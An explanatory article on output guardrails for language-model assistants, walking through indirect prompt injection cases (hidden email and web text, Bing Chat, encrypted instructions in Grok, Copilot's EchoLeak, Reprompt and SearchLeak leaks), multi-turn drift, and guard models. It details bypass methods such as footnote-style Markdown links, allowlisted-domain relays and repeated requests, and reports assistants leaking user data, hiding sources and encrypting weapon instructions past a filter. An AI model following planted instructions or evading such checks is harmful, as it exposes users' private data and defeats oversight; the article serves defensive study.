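# Checking a language model's answers for harm caused by hidden instructions in retrieved text and by drift in long conversations

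## How a harmless question can end in a harmful answer

A large language model is a program that extends a sequence of words by repeatedly adding a likely next piece. Chatbots, search assistants and software agents that send email or book travel all run on such models. Developers train the models to refuse harmful requests, and many also add separate checks. Input screening checks the user's message and text from elsewhere before the model answers. An output guardrail checks the model's answer, or the action it is about to take, and can block, rewrite, replace or flag it.

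Developers need to check the model's output partly because the user's latest message can be a poor guide to what the model will do. An email or web page that the assistant has read may contain its own instructions. A long conversation may also have gradually led the model to an answer it would not have given at the start.

### What the model receives

When someone types a question into an assistant, the model receives more than the question. The application adds the developer's system instructions, which set out the assistant's job and its limits, and the earlier turns of the conversation, including the model's own answers. If the assistant can search or open files, the application also adds retrieved content (web pages, emails, files or tool results) to help the model answer. The model's context consists of all this text and the new message.

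The application joins these parts into one sequence of tokens, the words and word fragments that a model processes. Hugging Face's developer guide *Chat templates* describes the procedure. The developer supplies a list of messages, each with its text and a role such as system, user or assistant. A template turns the list into a single string, usually with special markers where the speaker changes. For many models, the template ends the string with a marker that opens the assistant's turn, and the model continues from there. Without that last marker, the model may continue the user's message instead.

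The markers are themselves tokens in the sequence. The model has learned what usually follows them, but nothing enforces them. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, compares this with SQL injection, in which attackers typed commands into web forms and the database ran them. Programmers fixed that problem with parameterised queries, which set beforehand which part is the command and which part is data, so that the database cannot run the data whatever it contains. A language model has no such division; in David C's words, "there is only ever 'next token'". The weakness may therefore never go away completely.

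Developers can train a model to rank its sources. OpenAI's *Improving instruction hierarchy in frontier LLMs* (2026) ranks system instructions above the developer's, the developer's above the user's, and anything a tool returns last. After training on conflicting instructions, an experimental version of GPT-5 Mini raised its score from 0.76 to 0.91 on one test in which users try to override the developer. Its score stayed at 0.86 on another test, where system and developer instructions conflict. Training makes a model more likely to follow the ranking but doesn't guarantee it, whereas a parameterised query always keeps data separate from commands.

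Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, studied why role markers don't reliably control how models treat text. They wrapped identical passages of ordinary web text in the markers of five different roles, then trained a simple classifier to identify the role from a model's internal activity. Because the passages were identical, the classifier could learn only from the markers' effect on that activity. They then put an entire conversation about gardening inside the user's markers. The parts that sounded like a model's private reasoning still registered as 85% the model's own reasoning and only 2% user text, so the model was distinguishing roles by how the text sounded. In 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data through planted instructions, the attackers' success rate rose from 2% where this confusion was weakest to 70% where it was strongest.

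### A summary of the week's email

Suppose the owner of a small firm asks an assistant to summarise the week's email. The application fetches forty messages and adds their text to the model's context. One of them looks like a supplier's newsletter, but it contains a passage in white text on a white background telling any software that reads the mailbox to report that the supplier has a new bank account. The owner wouldn't notice the passage on the screen, but the model receives it in the same form as the rest of the text. If the model treats the passage as an instruction, the summary will be accurate except for a line about the new account for Friday's invoice.

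This is an indirect prompt injection, in which a third party puts instructions in retrieved content and the model follows them. Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2023) introduced the term in *Not what you've signed up for*. The attacks they describe include stealing the user's data, committing fraud, gaining access to connected systems, spreading malicious links, producing false or slanted summaries, and disabling the assistant. An assistant that can read and send email is especially vulnerable, because one planted message could make it forward that message to other people.

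The owner's latest message asks for a summary of the week's email, so a check on that message finds no harm and rightly lets it through. Ahmed, Saleem and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Layered Security Framework Against Prompt Injection in RAG-Based Chatbots* that a defence inspecting only the user's turn cannot detect a planted document, and that one such document can affect everyone whose question retrieves it. Screening the emails as well would help somewhat, but David C is wary of filters that search for known phrases because an attacker can reword an instruction in endless ways.

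Hidden text of this sort is easy to produce. *The Attack That Arrived as a Footnote* (Howard, 2026) describes a harmless trial using an algebra quiz with five visible questions and another that existed only in the file's text layer. Two AI assistants, Claude and Codex, solved the hidden question along with the rest. Criminals are trying it too. In October 2026, *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that the security company Barracuda had found phishing emails designed to manipulate AI assistants as well as human readers.

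The best models now resist most attempts. According to The Decoder, planted instructions failed against Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 in all 129 scenarios of a browser test. On a broader test by the security firm Gray Swan, the attack success rate (the share of attempts, or of attacked scenarios, in which the attacker reaches the goal) was 2.0% after fifteen tries, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8. However, these results come from a fixed set of tests, and Ye and colleagues note that human testers have often reached success rates close to 100% against earlier models with near-perfect benchmark scores. Even a low rate leaves some victims, because it costs almost nothing to send an email to a hundred thousand mailboxes.

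### Five requests about a neighbour

Harm can also build up with no third party involved. In another invented example, a man whose neighbour plays loud music asks an assistant for a polite letter of complaint. He then asks for a firmer version. Next he asks for a line saying that her car is in the drive from half past six every evening, so that she cannot pretend to have been out. In his fourth message, he asks the assistant to remove the offer to talk things over. His fifth is "Good, now shorter and colder." The assistant returns a three-sentence letter saying that the noise must stop, that the writer knows when she gets home, and that there will not be another letter.

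If the man had asked at the start for a note to frighten a woman by showing her that someone watches her movements, the assistant would very probably have refused. This is an example of drift, in which a model gradually moves over a conversation towards answers it would have refused or avoided at the beginning. Drift can happen without anyone planning it. The man may only have been angry, and may not have noticed what the letter had turned into. When someone deliberately approaches a harmful request through a series of milder ones, it is called a multi-turn attack. Crescendo is a well-known published method of this kind.

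The context partly explains why the model complies. By the fifth turn, it contains four earlier requests and four of the model's own drafts, so the most natural continuation is a fifth draft slightly different from the fourth. Refusing would break the pattern that fills most of the context. A check on the latest message receives only "Good, now shorter and colder," which people also write about harmless texts such as cover letters and wedding speeches.

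A model's behaviour on single messages does not directly predict its behaviour over several turns, and developers measure the two separately. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models had, but did about as well as its predecessor, Mythos 5, in multi-turn tests.

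### Checks on the answer

In both examples, the trouble shows up in the model's output, if it shows up at all. If an output guardrail classifies the email summary as suspicious, it could block the summary, so that the owner gets an error or nothing. It could also rewrite the summary without the line about the bank account, or replace it with a fixed text, perhaps a warning that one of the messages looks suspicious. Or it could flag the summary, which lets it through but records it for a person or another program to examine. Each of these is a nuisance when the summary was fine, so the false alarm rate, the share of harmless answers or conversations that the guardrail wrongly flags, matters as well as the share of harm it catches.

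Output checks usually work alongside other defences. Ahmed and colleagues combined input screening, a rule that retrieved text may not override the operator's instructions, and an output check. The combination cut the attack success rate from 71.4% to 11.3% on 5,080 harmless and hostile samples, with a false alarm rate of 4.8%. The best single layer they compared did 27.3 percentage points worse. The test used older models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Mistral 7B), so the gap may be a different size for current ones.

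Many output guardrails rely on a guard model, which is a language model or classifier trained to label messages or answers as safe or unsafe. Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023) at Meta released an early and influential one, Llama Guard. It takes a conversation and a written policy, and returns "safe" or "unsafe" together with the categories that the text violates. The original six categories included violence and hate, criminal planning, and self-harm, and a developer can change them by editing the policy. Llama Guard judges the user's message and the assistant's answer as separate tasks, because a harmless question can get a harmful answer. In the designers' example, someone asks how to buy a tiger in America, and the assistant advises stealing one from a zoo. On Meta's own test set, the model scored 0.953 for answers, on a scale where 1 is perfect, against 0.769 for OpenAI's moderation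 tool of the time. Its training data came from 13,997 prompts and responses, and the designers used only opening messages as prompts, discarding the later turns of the original conversations. Llama Guard therefore accepts a long conversation, but its designers had not trained it on one like the exchange about the neighbour. They also conceded that it might be open to prompt injection.

NeMo Guardrails, a free toolkit from NVIDIA, lets developers program checks around a model. As described in *NeMo Guardrails* (Rebedea, Dinu and colleagues, 2023), it sits between the user and the model, so both the user's message and the model's answer pass through it. Developers write rules for how a conversation may proceed, partly because, as Rebedea and colleagues observed, models easily veer off topic over several turns. One output check uses a language model to judge whether the answer is legal, ethical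 and harmless, and the developer can have a default text replace an answer that fails. With checks on both input and output, a system using GPT-3.5 stopped close to 99% of harmful requests and wrongly stopped 2% of helpful ones. Without the checks, the model stopped 93% of harmful requests. Another check tests whether the retrieved text supports the answer, and it was right about 80% of the time. It would probably pass the line about the bank account, because the email does support it. The toolkit has since grown, and NVIDIA's *Guardrail Types* now lists five places for a check: the user's input, the retrieved documents, the course of the dialogue, the calls to tools, and the output.

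### What a check sees, when it acts and what it looks for

Whether an output guardrail could have caught a particular failure depends first on its view, meaning the material it receives. The narrowest view is the answer alone. The summary then looks like ordinary office prose, and the letter is unpleasant but hard to judge without knowing who is writing to whom. An exchange classifier judges the answer together with the input that produced it, which in the simplest case is the last message. That adds little here, since the man asked for a shorter and colder letter. A guardrail that also receives the documents might find the white text behind the line about the bank. One that receives the whole conversation can detect that a complaint about noise has become a threat. The view can even include the model's internal activity, where the classifiers of Ye and colleagues detected the confusion that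 predicts a successful attack before the model had produced any of its answer.

Giving the guard model more context makes the check slower and more expensive. A guard model that reads the forty emails also reads the planted passage and can follow its instructions.

Chat products usually show an answer while the model is still generating it, so that users don't have to wait. A guardrail may therefore run during generation, on an unfinished text, or afterward, when the user has read most of the answer. NVIDIA's *Output Rail Streaming Configuration* describes a mode in which NeMo Guardrails collects 200 tokens (about 150 English words), sends them to the user, and only then checks them. If they fail, the stream stops with an error, but the user already has the text. Each check covers the new tokens plus the last 50 from the previous chunk, so no single check covers a long answer in full. The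 developer can choose to run the check before sending the text, but the answer then starts to appear later.

*Persona Guardrail* (Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues, 2026) describes Uber's checks for customer-facing agents. The output check must finish before the user receives a response, and much of the engineering goes into keeping that delay short. This protects the person reading the answer, but it does less when an agent acts along the way, and Pal and colleagues say their guardrail does not inspect those intermediate actions. By the time the check runs on the final response, an agent may already have sent an email that can't be recalled.

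A check on an agent's actions has to run before they happen and in the right place. *guardscope* (Toyoda, Leung and U, 2026) points out that a control can check only the actions that pass through it. The paper counts fifteen paths by which an agent's decision can take effect, from a call to a remote tool to a background process that keeps running after the task has ended. According to its analysis, five of these paths bypass every kind of control except one in the operating system's kernel.

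Guardrails differ, finally, in the harm they look for. They traditionally target forbidden content, such as a threat or instructions for a weapon, which a check can often recognise from the answer alone. Leaked data is harder to recognise, because an account number is fine in an answer to its owner but is a leak inside a web link to a stranger's server. Microsoft's Copilot assistant has leaked data through answers that went through checks. An action nobody asked for may also look ordinary. Forwarding a message is routine for an email assistant, and only the user's request shows whether anyone wanted it. A false or slanted answer may show none of these signs. The line about the supplier's new account contains no forbidden word, reveals no confidential data and triggers no action. To catch it, a guardrail would have to trace the claim to the hidden passage and recognise that passage as planted,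 or compare the account number with a record from outside the mailbox.

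## Instructions hidden in web pages, from Bing Chat in 2023 to Grok in 2026

The newsletter with the false bank account was an invented example, but researchers built working attacks of the same kind almost as soon as chatbots could read web pages. In early 2023 Microsoft offered Bing Chat, a search assistant running on OpenAI's GPT-4, in a sidebar of its Edge browser, where it could read the open page if the user allowed it. Greshake and colleagues made web pages containing instructions that visitors couldn't see. When they opened the pages in Edge and chatted with the assistant, it followed the instructions. The programmer Simon Willison, in *Indirect Prompt Injection on Bing Chat*, called letting chatbots take in arbitrary text from untrusted sources "a huge recipe for trouble".

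### The first demonstrations

Greshake and colleagues put most of the Bing Chat instructions in HTML comments, which are notes in a page's code that browsers don't display. On one page they set the text at font size zero. They also encoded instructions in Base64, a standard way of writing data as a string of letters and digits, and Bing Chat decoded and followed them. They kept the test pages on their own computers so that no other user's assistant could retrieve them.

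Whether a hidden instruction reaches the model depends on the software that converts the page to text. In *Hidden prompts in web content*, Saxton (2026) published a fake council page about bin collections with six instructions for AI assistants, five of them hidden from human readers. The text extractors left out the two instructions placed in an HTML comment and in the description attached to an image. They passed on the other four, including one in white text on a white background and one in a block hidden by the page's styling, because extractors ignore styling.

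Greshake and colleagues also attacked GitHub Copilot, which suggests code to programmers, and a set of mock applications they built on OpenAI's models, with pretend email, an address book, web search and a memory. A comment planted in an imported package could steer Copilot's suggestions, but the effect weakened considerably inside larger programs. In one mock application, a short comment hidden in an article about Albert Einstein only instructed the model to search for a certain keyword. The search brought in a second set of instructions, which could be as long and conspicuous as the attacker liked because the user would never see it. In another, the model saved part of the attack to its memory and was influenced by it again in a later session.

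These were demonstrations, and the researchers did not measure success rates. They observed that the instructions were easy to write and that many worked on the first attempt, including some with spelling mistakes.

Bing Chat ended the session when a user typed in a known jailbreak, a prompt designed to get round a model's safety training, but it didn't apply this check to text from web pages. It also had something like an output guardrail, which deleted an answer partway through if it clearly broke the rules. However, the planted instructions remained in the context, and the assistant kept following them when the user asked a follow-up question.

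### What each harm leaves in the answer

Greshake and colleagues grouped their attacks by the attacker's goal, but an output guardrail's chance of catching an attack depends more on what the attack leaves in the answer.

Attacks that steal data often send it out through a link. In one test, hidden text told Bing Chat to learn the user's real name, which a government might want in order to identify a journalist. The researchers, playing the user, asked about the next day's weather. Bing Chat answered, then asked about their plans, their job and whether they wrote under their own name. After they gave a name, it recommended an exclusive website and supplied a link ending in the jumbled letters of the name. The hidden text had not mentioned any of these tactics.

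A guardrail could flag that answer without reading the planted page. It could check the link's destination against a list of approved sites, or block links that end in an unexplained string of characters. Checking the destination is safer than searching the link for the user's data, since a search for the user's name would have missed it in its jumbled form. Microsoft later relied on similar link checks in Copilot, and attackers found ways to bypass them.

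An assistant can also leak data in a search query or a request for another page, without showing it in the answer. In the mock email application, the assistant read the address book and forwarded the planted message to the people in it. Stopping either requires checking the assistant's actions.

Greshake and colleagues had Bing Chat persuade the user that they had won an Amazon gift card and needed to verify their account to claim it. The assistant added its own warning that the offer would soon end. A guard model trained on scams would have a good chance of recognising this from the answer alone. It would do less well with another demonstration, in which the assistant included a malicious link among its suggestions for further reading. Search assistants routinely end their answers with such suggestions, so only the link's destination was wrong.

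A phishing message can also look normal in the app where it appears. Vissers and Van hamme (2026), in *How we helped Bunq secure their financial AI assistant*, describe a test by their security company, Blue41, at Bunq, a digital bank with more than 20 million customers. They sent a customer €0.02 and put instructions in the payment's description. When the customer asked the bank's assistant about recent transactions, it displayed what looked like a genuine request from the bank to log in again. Bunq had guardrails, but the description looked like ordinary transaction data when read on its own. A request to log in to a bank would be easy to catch in a recipe chatbot, but it looks normal in a banking app, so a guardrail would need the information that this assistant never makes such requests. Bunq has since fixed the problem.

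False or slanted answers may leave no trace. Greshake and colleagues got Bing Chat to say that Einstein had not won a Nobel Prize, to summarise search results incorrectly, and to slant its political answers to suit a conservative or liberal reader. They also got it to omit *The New York Times* from its news summaries. When they asked why, Bing Chat searched for evidence against the newspaper and cited an article about the *Times* losing its verified badge on Twitter as proof that the newspaper had lost credibility.

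A guard model could catch the claim about Einstein from general knowledge, but it can't do that for a fact that appears only in the documents. The visible text on Saxton's page gave the price of the bin subscription as £52 a year, and one of the instructions that got through was to report it as free. Nobody would design a filter to stop "The subscription is free", because it is an ordinary sentence. Omissions are even harder to catch, since every sentence in a news summary that leaves out *The New York Times* may be true.

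An output guardrail without access to the documents has a fair chance of catching stolen data in a link or a crude scam. It is less likely to catch a scam that fits the setting, and it has almost no chance of catching a false or missing statement about the documents' contents. Greshake and colleagues similarly suggested that a supervising model that did not read the input might detect some scams but would probably miss disinformation. Letting it read the input would expose it to the same instructions, while a simpler classifier that can't follow instructions may not understand cleverly hidden text.

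### Encrypted instructions in Grok

Greshake and colleagues also predicted that once models could run programs, attackers would encrypt their instructions so that safeguards scanning the page could not recognise them. In *Zero-click Grok data theft*, published on 20 August 2026, the security company Adversa AI described an attack of this kind on xAI's chatbot, Grok, but withheld the working details.

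The user asks Grok to summarise a web page that contains encrypted text and what is needed to decrypt it. Input screening classifies text but doesn't run programs, so it can't decrypt the text and lets the page through. Grok then decrypts it by running code in a sandbox (a closed-off environment), and the attacker's instructions enter the context as the output of that code. According to Adversa AI, the model gives more authority to such output than to text from a web page. This is the reverse of a ranking like OpenAI's, which gives the least authority to anything a tool returns.

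In the demonstration, the decrypted instructions made Grok collect the user's name, approximate location, subscription level and every prompt from the conversation. Grok put this data into a web address and opened the address, which sent it all to the attacker's server. The user did not click on anything and got no warning.

A check on Grok's written answer would have come too late, because the data left before the summary was finished. It might also have found nothing wrong, since the summary could have been accurate. The last place to notice the theft was the outgoing request, which carried the user's own words to a site the user had never mentioned. Adversa AI recommends that a person confirm any new destination after seeing exactly what the agent is about to send, and that the system refuse the request when no person is available. It also recommends watching for an agent that reads an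 untrusted page, runs code, and then contacts an unfamiliar server. Each step is normal for an agent, but the combination is less so. Adversa AI sells a product that does this monitoring and reports that the product stopped a copy of the attack on a coding agent, though the company hasn't published a false alarm rate.

The same technique can defeat an output guardrail. In a second demonstration, the researchers acted as the user and got Google's Gemini to write instructions for an incendiary weapon, which it would normally refuse to give. Gemini encrypted the text inside its sandbox before answering, so the filter on its output received only scrambled characters. A guardrail could block answers it can't read, but it would then also block encrypted text that people had requested for good reasons. By August the attack worked much less often on Gemini, and Adversa AI could not determine why.

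Adversa AI had reported the Grok attack to xAI on 3 June. xAI acknowledged the report but gave no date for a fix, and did not reply to further messages on 4 and 10 August. The attack still worked on 19 August, and Ars Technica's *Grok exfiltrates user data when malicious instructions are encrypted* (2026) found that Grok was still leaking data when the article was published a day later. SpaceX, which had bought xAI earlier in the year, did not respond to questions for The Register's *Grok chat duped into swallowing injected instructions*. xAI had treated earlier warnings similarly. Willison's *Security ProbLLMs in xAI's Grok* quotes a researcher who spent weeks in 2024 answering the company's questions about prompt injection before it closed every report as "Informational".

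### The sixth quiz question

Unlike the Grok attack, which produced a suspicious request, James Howard's algebra quiz produced nothing that a guardrail would normally look for. The quiz had a sixth question hidden in the file's text layer. When Howard asked Claude and Codex for a complete answer sheet, both included the hidden question and answered it correctly. As a control, he made the same request with an ordinary version that looked identical on the page, and both solved only the five printed questions and an optional challenge.

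Neither assistant visibly complied with the file's other hidden requests, which included one for the AI system's name and version, one involving a cryptographic signature, and one for a phrase from *The Shining*. Codex wrote that it was treating notes addressed to AI as content, not as instructions, but it still solved the sixth question. Claude explained that this question was missing from the printed page and that it had included the question for completeness.

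A likely explanation is that the other requests looked like commands from a stranger, while the sixth question looked like part of the quiz the user wanted answered. Howard describes the problem as one of authority, because the hidden text determined how much work the assistant did.

An output guardrail would have passed the answer sheet, even if it was good enough to check the algebra. To detect the change, it would have needed an image of the printed page and a reason to count the questions. Here the assistants' own remarks revealed the change, and an extra algebra problem is harmless. But if the file were a list of invoices to pay, a sixth item could be a payment to a thief.

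Howard ran each version only once with each assistant, so the experiment can't show how often this happens. It does show that an assistant can recognise hidden text and refuse its obvious commands, but still let the text change the task.

### The lethal trifecta

Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, names the three abilities that together let an attacker steal data through an assistant: access to private data, reading text that an attacker could have written, and some way of sending information out. Grok had all three, since it held the user's conversation, read the attacker's page and could open web addresses.

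Willison advises people to avoid the combination and distrusts products that promise to detect attacks. Vendors often advertise that they catch "95% of attacks", which Willison calls a failing grade in web security. If each attempt independently has a 5% chance of success, an attacker has a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in 14 attempts, and about a 90% chance in 45. Real attempts are not independent, but an attacker who can buy the same product and test different wordings against it will probably do better than this. Models have improved since Willison wrote in June 2025, so each attempt is less likely to work, but attackers can still try repeatedly.

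Removing one of the three abilities can prevent theft even when the attack isn't recognised. If an assistant can't contact the outside world, planted text may still fool it but can't make it send data out. The Register reports that the theft that worked on Grok doesn't work on Gemini, because code running in Gemini's sandbox can't reach outside websites. Willison lists 17 cases from April 2023 to June 2025 in which researchers found this kind of weakness in real products, including ChatGPT and Slack. He says vendors promptly fixed almost all of them, usually by closing the route by which data could leave.

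Closing every route is difficult, though. An assistant can send data out by loading an image or by showing a link for the user to click. Many people also connect tools from different makers to one assistant, often through a shared standard called the Model Context Protocol, and no single vendor controls the result. One such tool, for the code-hosting site GitHub, had all three abilities by itself: it could read public comments that anyone could write, open private code and publish changes. Email assistants have the first two because strangers write to the same mailbox that holds the owner's private messages. Only sending can be restricted, and an assistant that can't send email is less useful. One compromise is to ask the owner to approve each new recipient, much as Adversa AI suggests for web addresses, but this works only if the owner reads the requests before agreeing to them.

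The trifecta also covers only data theft. Cutting the assistant off from the internet would not prevent the fake login request at the bank or a false price for bin collections, because both reach the user through the answer itself. Preventing these requires keeping untrusted text away from the model. Vissers and Van hamme recommend leaving payment descriptions out of the model's context unless the customer's question requires them. A bank can often do this, but an assistant that summarises web pages has to read untrusted text.

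### Attacks in the wild

Most of the attacks described so far were researchers' tests. The available counts suggest that real attempts were still rare in 2026. Andrews (2026), in *Prompt injection in HTTP headers*, searched 217 million web server responses for messages to AI agents in the headers, the technical lines a server sends before a page. Andrews found such messages on 7,959 sites, but only 30 were injection attempts. Signals Corps, the security company that published the study, also examined llms.txt files, which are meant for AI systems to read, on 113,457 sites and found two attempts. Neither search covered the pages' visible and hidden text, which held the instructions in the Bing Chat and Grok attacks, so the true number could be much higher.

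Underhill (2026), in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks*, reported in August that criminals were developing tools to target AI agents. Walsh (2026), in *Prompt Injections Just Proved Something SEO Has Known For 25 Years*, reports that white text on a white background, which website owners once used to fool search engines, has turned up in a US court filing.

*Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the best-documented cases, two campaigns that the security company Zscaler found on the open web. In both, the attackers pushed their sites up the search rankings and hid instructions off-screen or in data that only machines read. The first site posed as documentation for a programming library and instructed coding agents to fix an error by sending $3 to the attacker's cryptocurrency wallet for a licence key. Zscaler tested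 its own agent on the site with 26 different models, and four of them paid. A $3 software licence doesn't look harmful, so a guardrail would have had to check whether the user wanted to buy anything. Researchers have since built that question into checks on planned actions.

The second site imitated DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings, and contained hidden instructions for agents to treat it as the authoritative version. In Zscaler's tests, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 rated the fake site as legitimate when they had nothing to compare it with. When Zscaler also gave the models the address of the real DeBank, none of them mistook the fake site for the real one.

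## Microsoft Copilot: four data leaks through checked answers

Checking where a link leads is one of the easier jobs for an output guardrail, because it doesn't require understanding the text around the link. Microsoft built several such checks into Copilot, its AI assistant. Between June 2025 and August 2026, security researchers published four ways of getting private data past them: EchoLeak, Reprompt, SearchLeak and CoSnitch.

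EchoLeak and SearchLeak affected Microsoft 365 Copilot, the version companies buy for their staff, which can search an employee's email, files and chats. Reprompt and CoSnitch affected Copilot Personal, the consumer version. Microsoft has fixed all four, and nobody has reported evidence that criminals used them.

In each case, Copilot wrote private data into a web address. Requesting the address sends it to the server, so the server's owner can read the data even if no page exists there. A link in an answer leaks the data only if the user clicks on it, but an image can leak the data as soon as it appears, because the browser requests images automatically. Microsoft had already given an example of such an attack, in which an email makes an assistant look for password-reset messages and send their contents out through an image address.

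### EchoLeak: a link format that the filter missed

The startup Aim Security found EchoLeak in January 2025. The attack begins with an email to an employee that contains instructions for Copilot. When the employee later asks Copilot a question about work, Copilot retrieves the email along with other material. It follows the instructions and puts the most sensitive information in its context into a web address in its answer. The employee doesn't have to open the email or click on anything.

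Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, explains that the researchers made this likely by filling the email with sections on common office topics, such as onboarding and leave, so that Copilot would retrieve it for many questions. They also included a request not to mention the email, supposedly for compliance reasons, and Copilot left the email out of the sources it listed.

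The email first had to get past a classifier that Microsoft uses to screen input for instructions aimed at the assistant. The researchers addressed their instructions to the human recipient and never mentioned AI, and the classifier let the email through. Work email is full of instructions to its recipients, so a stricter classifier would probably have blocked many ordinary messages.

Copilot's answer then went through an output guardrail that was meant to remove links to outside sites. Models usually write in Markdown, a simple notation that an application turns into headings, links and pictures. The most common way to write a Markdown link puts the address directly after the link's text, but another puts it further down, like a footnote. Microsoft's guardrail removed the common kind but missed the footnote kind. The program that displayed the answer supported both, so the link appeared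 on the screen and worked. The guardrail also missed images written in the footnote style.

The filter failed because it didn't recognise every link format that the display program did. Microsoft could add the missing format to the filter, but Ravia found several variants that got through, and there may be others. It is safer to parse the answer the way the display program will, preferably with the same code, and then check the resulting links and images. Any format the parser doesn't recognise will then appear on the screen as harmless text. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025), a case study based on public information, recommends restricting answers to a small, safe part of Markdown and dropping everything else.

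### The browser's list of permitted sites

As soon as the image appeared in the answer, the browser would normally have requested it from the attacker's server, but a content security policy blocked the request.

A website can send the browser such a policy with a page, listing the servers from which the page may load images, programs and other material. Before loading an image, the browser checks the image's address against the list. If the server isn't listed, the browser doesn't send the request, so the data in the address stays on the user's computer. Microsoft's list for the Copilot page had about thirty entries, nearly all for its own services.

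Content security policies are older than chatbots, but they count as output guardrails here because they are separate from the model and block part of an answer before that part can have any effect. The browser only compares the address with the policy's list, so the result is the same whether the address contains a company logo's file name or somebody's password. This is a great advantage against prompt injection, because an attacker can't use persuasive text to get an exception to the list.

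In an account of its defences published a month after EchoLeak became public, Microsoft (2025) calls such measures deterministic, meaning that they guarantee a particular attack will fail. A classifier is a probabilistic defence and only makes an attack less likely to succeed. Microsoft prefers deterministic defences where it can build them, and designs its products assuming that some injections will get past the classifiers.

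But the guarantee can fail if a site on the list fetches content from addresses that are not on it. Microsoft's list included Teams, its chat and meeting application, which had a service that did this. The researchers placed the attacker's address, with the stolen data in it, inside a Teams address. The browser found Teams on the list and sent the request, and Teams then contacted the attacker's server. The researchers had already found a similar service on SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing platform, but using it required the victim to accept an invitation to the attacker's site, while the Teams service required no action from the victim.

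The people who maintain such a list therefore have to treat every permitted site that fetches other addresses as a way for data to leak, along with every site that stores what strangers send it. In January 2026 Willison described a leak from Superhuman, an email application whose policy permitted images from docs.google.com. That domain also hosts Google Forms, which saves the data in a request. An untrusted email made Superhuman's assistant submit the contents of dozens of private messages, some financial or medical, to an attacker's form. Superhuman treated the problem as urgent and fixed it.

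Reddy and Gujral compared eight defences against an attack like EchoLeak, but ran no experiments. They expected four to stop data from leaving without the user clicking anything: a strict content security policy, a list of permitted addresses, a server that loads only approved images, and human approval. They expected the other four to fail to do this, including labels on untrusted text and a monitor that searches outgoing data for personal details. Their expectations are plausible because the first four defences control where data can go, but EchoLeak got past a content security policy that was not strict enough.

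EchoLeak is listed in the international catalogue of software flaws as CVE-2025-32711. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), an entry in the Spanish cybersecurity institute's database, rates it critical, with a severity of 9.3 out of 10. *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked* (Goldman, 2025) reports that the repair took five months. Microsoft attempted a fix in April and found further problems in May, and Aim waited until 11 June to publish. Microsoft told Goldman that it had dealt with the flaw before it affected any customers.

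### Reprompt: the second request

The data security company Varonis discovered the other three leaks. It reported the first, Reprompt, in August 2025, and Microsoft had fixed it by 13 January 2026, according to Windows Central (2026).

Many AI services support links that open the assistant with a question already entered. Varonis' *Reprompt* (2026) describes a link that led to the real Copilot site but contained an attacker's prompt. A single click made Copilot run the prompt in the victim's session. The prompt was an instruction to fetch a web address containing the victim's name.

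Copilot had two safeguards against this. It usually refused to open an address without a good reason, and it could remove sensitive data from an address before requesting it. The researchers got past the first safeguard by presenting the task as a puzzle for Copilot to help with. They got past the second by asking Copilot to do everything twice. In a test with an invented secret phrase, the safeguard removed the phrase from the first request but left it in the second. Varonis thinks Microsoft probably limited the check to the first request for speed.

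The check's designers seem to have assumed that a repeated request needed no further checking. But a repeated request also sends data, and the model may fill in the address differently the second time. A check on outgoing requests has to cover every request, including any that follow from the result of an earlier one.

Those follow-up requests caused most of the harm in Reprompt. The attacker's server answered each one with a new instruction, asking in turn for the time, the user's location and a summary of the user's last conversation. Because these instructions came from the server's replies, Reprompt was an indirect prompt injection from the second step on. The original link did not show what the attacker would take, and the theft continued after the victim closed the tab.

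A content security policy for the Copilot page couldn't have stopped these requests, because it governs what the browser loads for the page, and Copilot fetched the addresses itself. *Gemini Browsing Tool*, by the security company Tenable, describes the same gap in Google's assistant, Gemini. Google had restricted images and links in Gemini's answers, but those restrictions did not apply to the tool Gemini used to open web pages, which sent saved personal information and the user's location to an outside server. Tenable says its researchers looked for a leak through a tool because Gemini's displayed answers were already well protected. Google has since blocked this route.

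Microsoft said it had introduced protections against Reprompt and was working on more, according to SecurityWeek's *New ‘Reprompt’ Attack Silently Siphons Microsoft Copilot Data*. Malwarebytes' *“Reprompt” attack lets attackers steal data from Microsoft Copilot* (2026) reported no evidence that anyone had exploited it.

### SearchLeak: a check that ran after display

Reprompt did not affect companies using Microsoft 365 Copilot, but that product's search page also accepted prompts through links. Varonis' *SearchLeak* (15 June 2026) describes how a link could make Copilot search the victim's mailbox and put an email's subject line into an image address. The subject line alone can expose a login code, since many services put codes there.

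Microsoft had foreseen that an answer might contain image code. When Copilot finished an answer, the application marked the code as plain text so that the browser would display it without loading an image. However, the answer appeared on the screen while Copilot was still writing it, and the browser treated the code as a real image and requested it. That request sent the data out before the application made the code harmless. A victim might have noticed an odd-looking answer, but closing it would not have stopped the leak.

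It was wrong to assume that an answer has no effect until it is complete. The streaming mode in NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails carries a similar risk because it sends text to the user before checking it. A late check can still keep the user from seeing the rest of an abusive or dangerous answer, but it can't prevent a leak through an image address, because a single request to that address can carry all the stolen data.

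Varonis recommends making the answer safe at the moment of display. An application can do this and still stream the answer if it shows ordinary words as they arrive and holds back each link or image until it has received and checked the whole address. The delay would be barely noticeable. Using classifiers to judge the meaning of an answer as the model generates it is harder, because a few words are often not enough to tell whether the answer is harmful.

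The browser still loaded images only from permitted sites, so Varonis sent the request through Microsoft's search engine, Bing, which was already on the list that Ravia published in 2025. Bing lets people search with a picture and fetches that picture from whatever address they supply. Varonis put the attacker's address inside a Bing address, much as Aim had done with Teams. Permitting an entire domain also permits every feature that its owner adds later. Microsoft wrote after EchoLeak that when somebody reports a flaw, it also looks for variants and tries to protect against the whole class. SearchLeak is hard to reconcile with that, although a company with so many services may find it difficult to track which of them fetch outside addresses.

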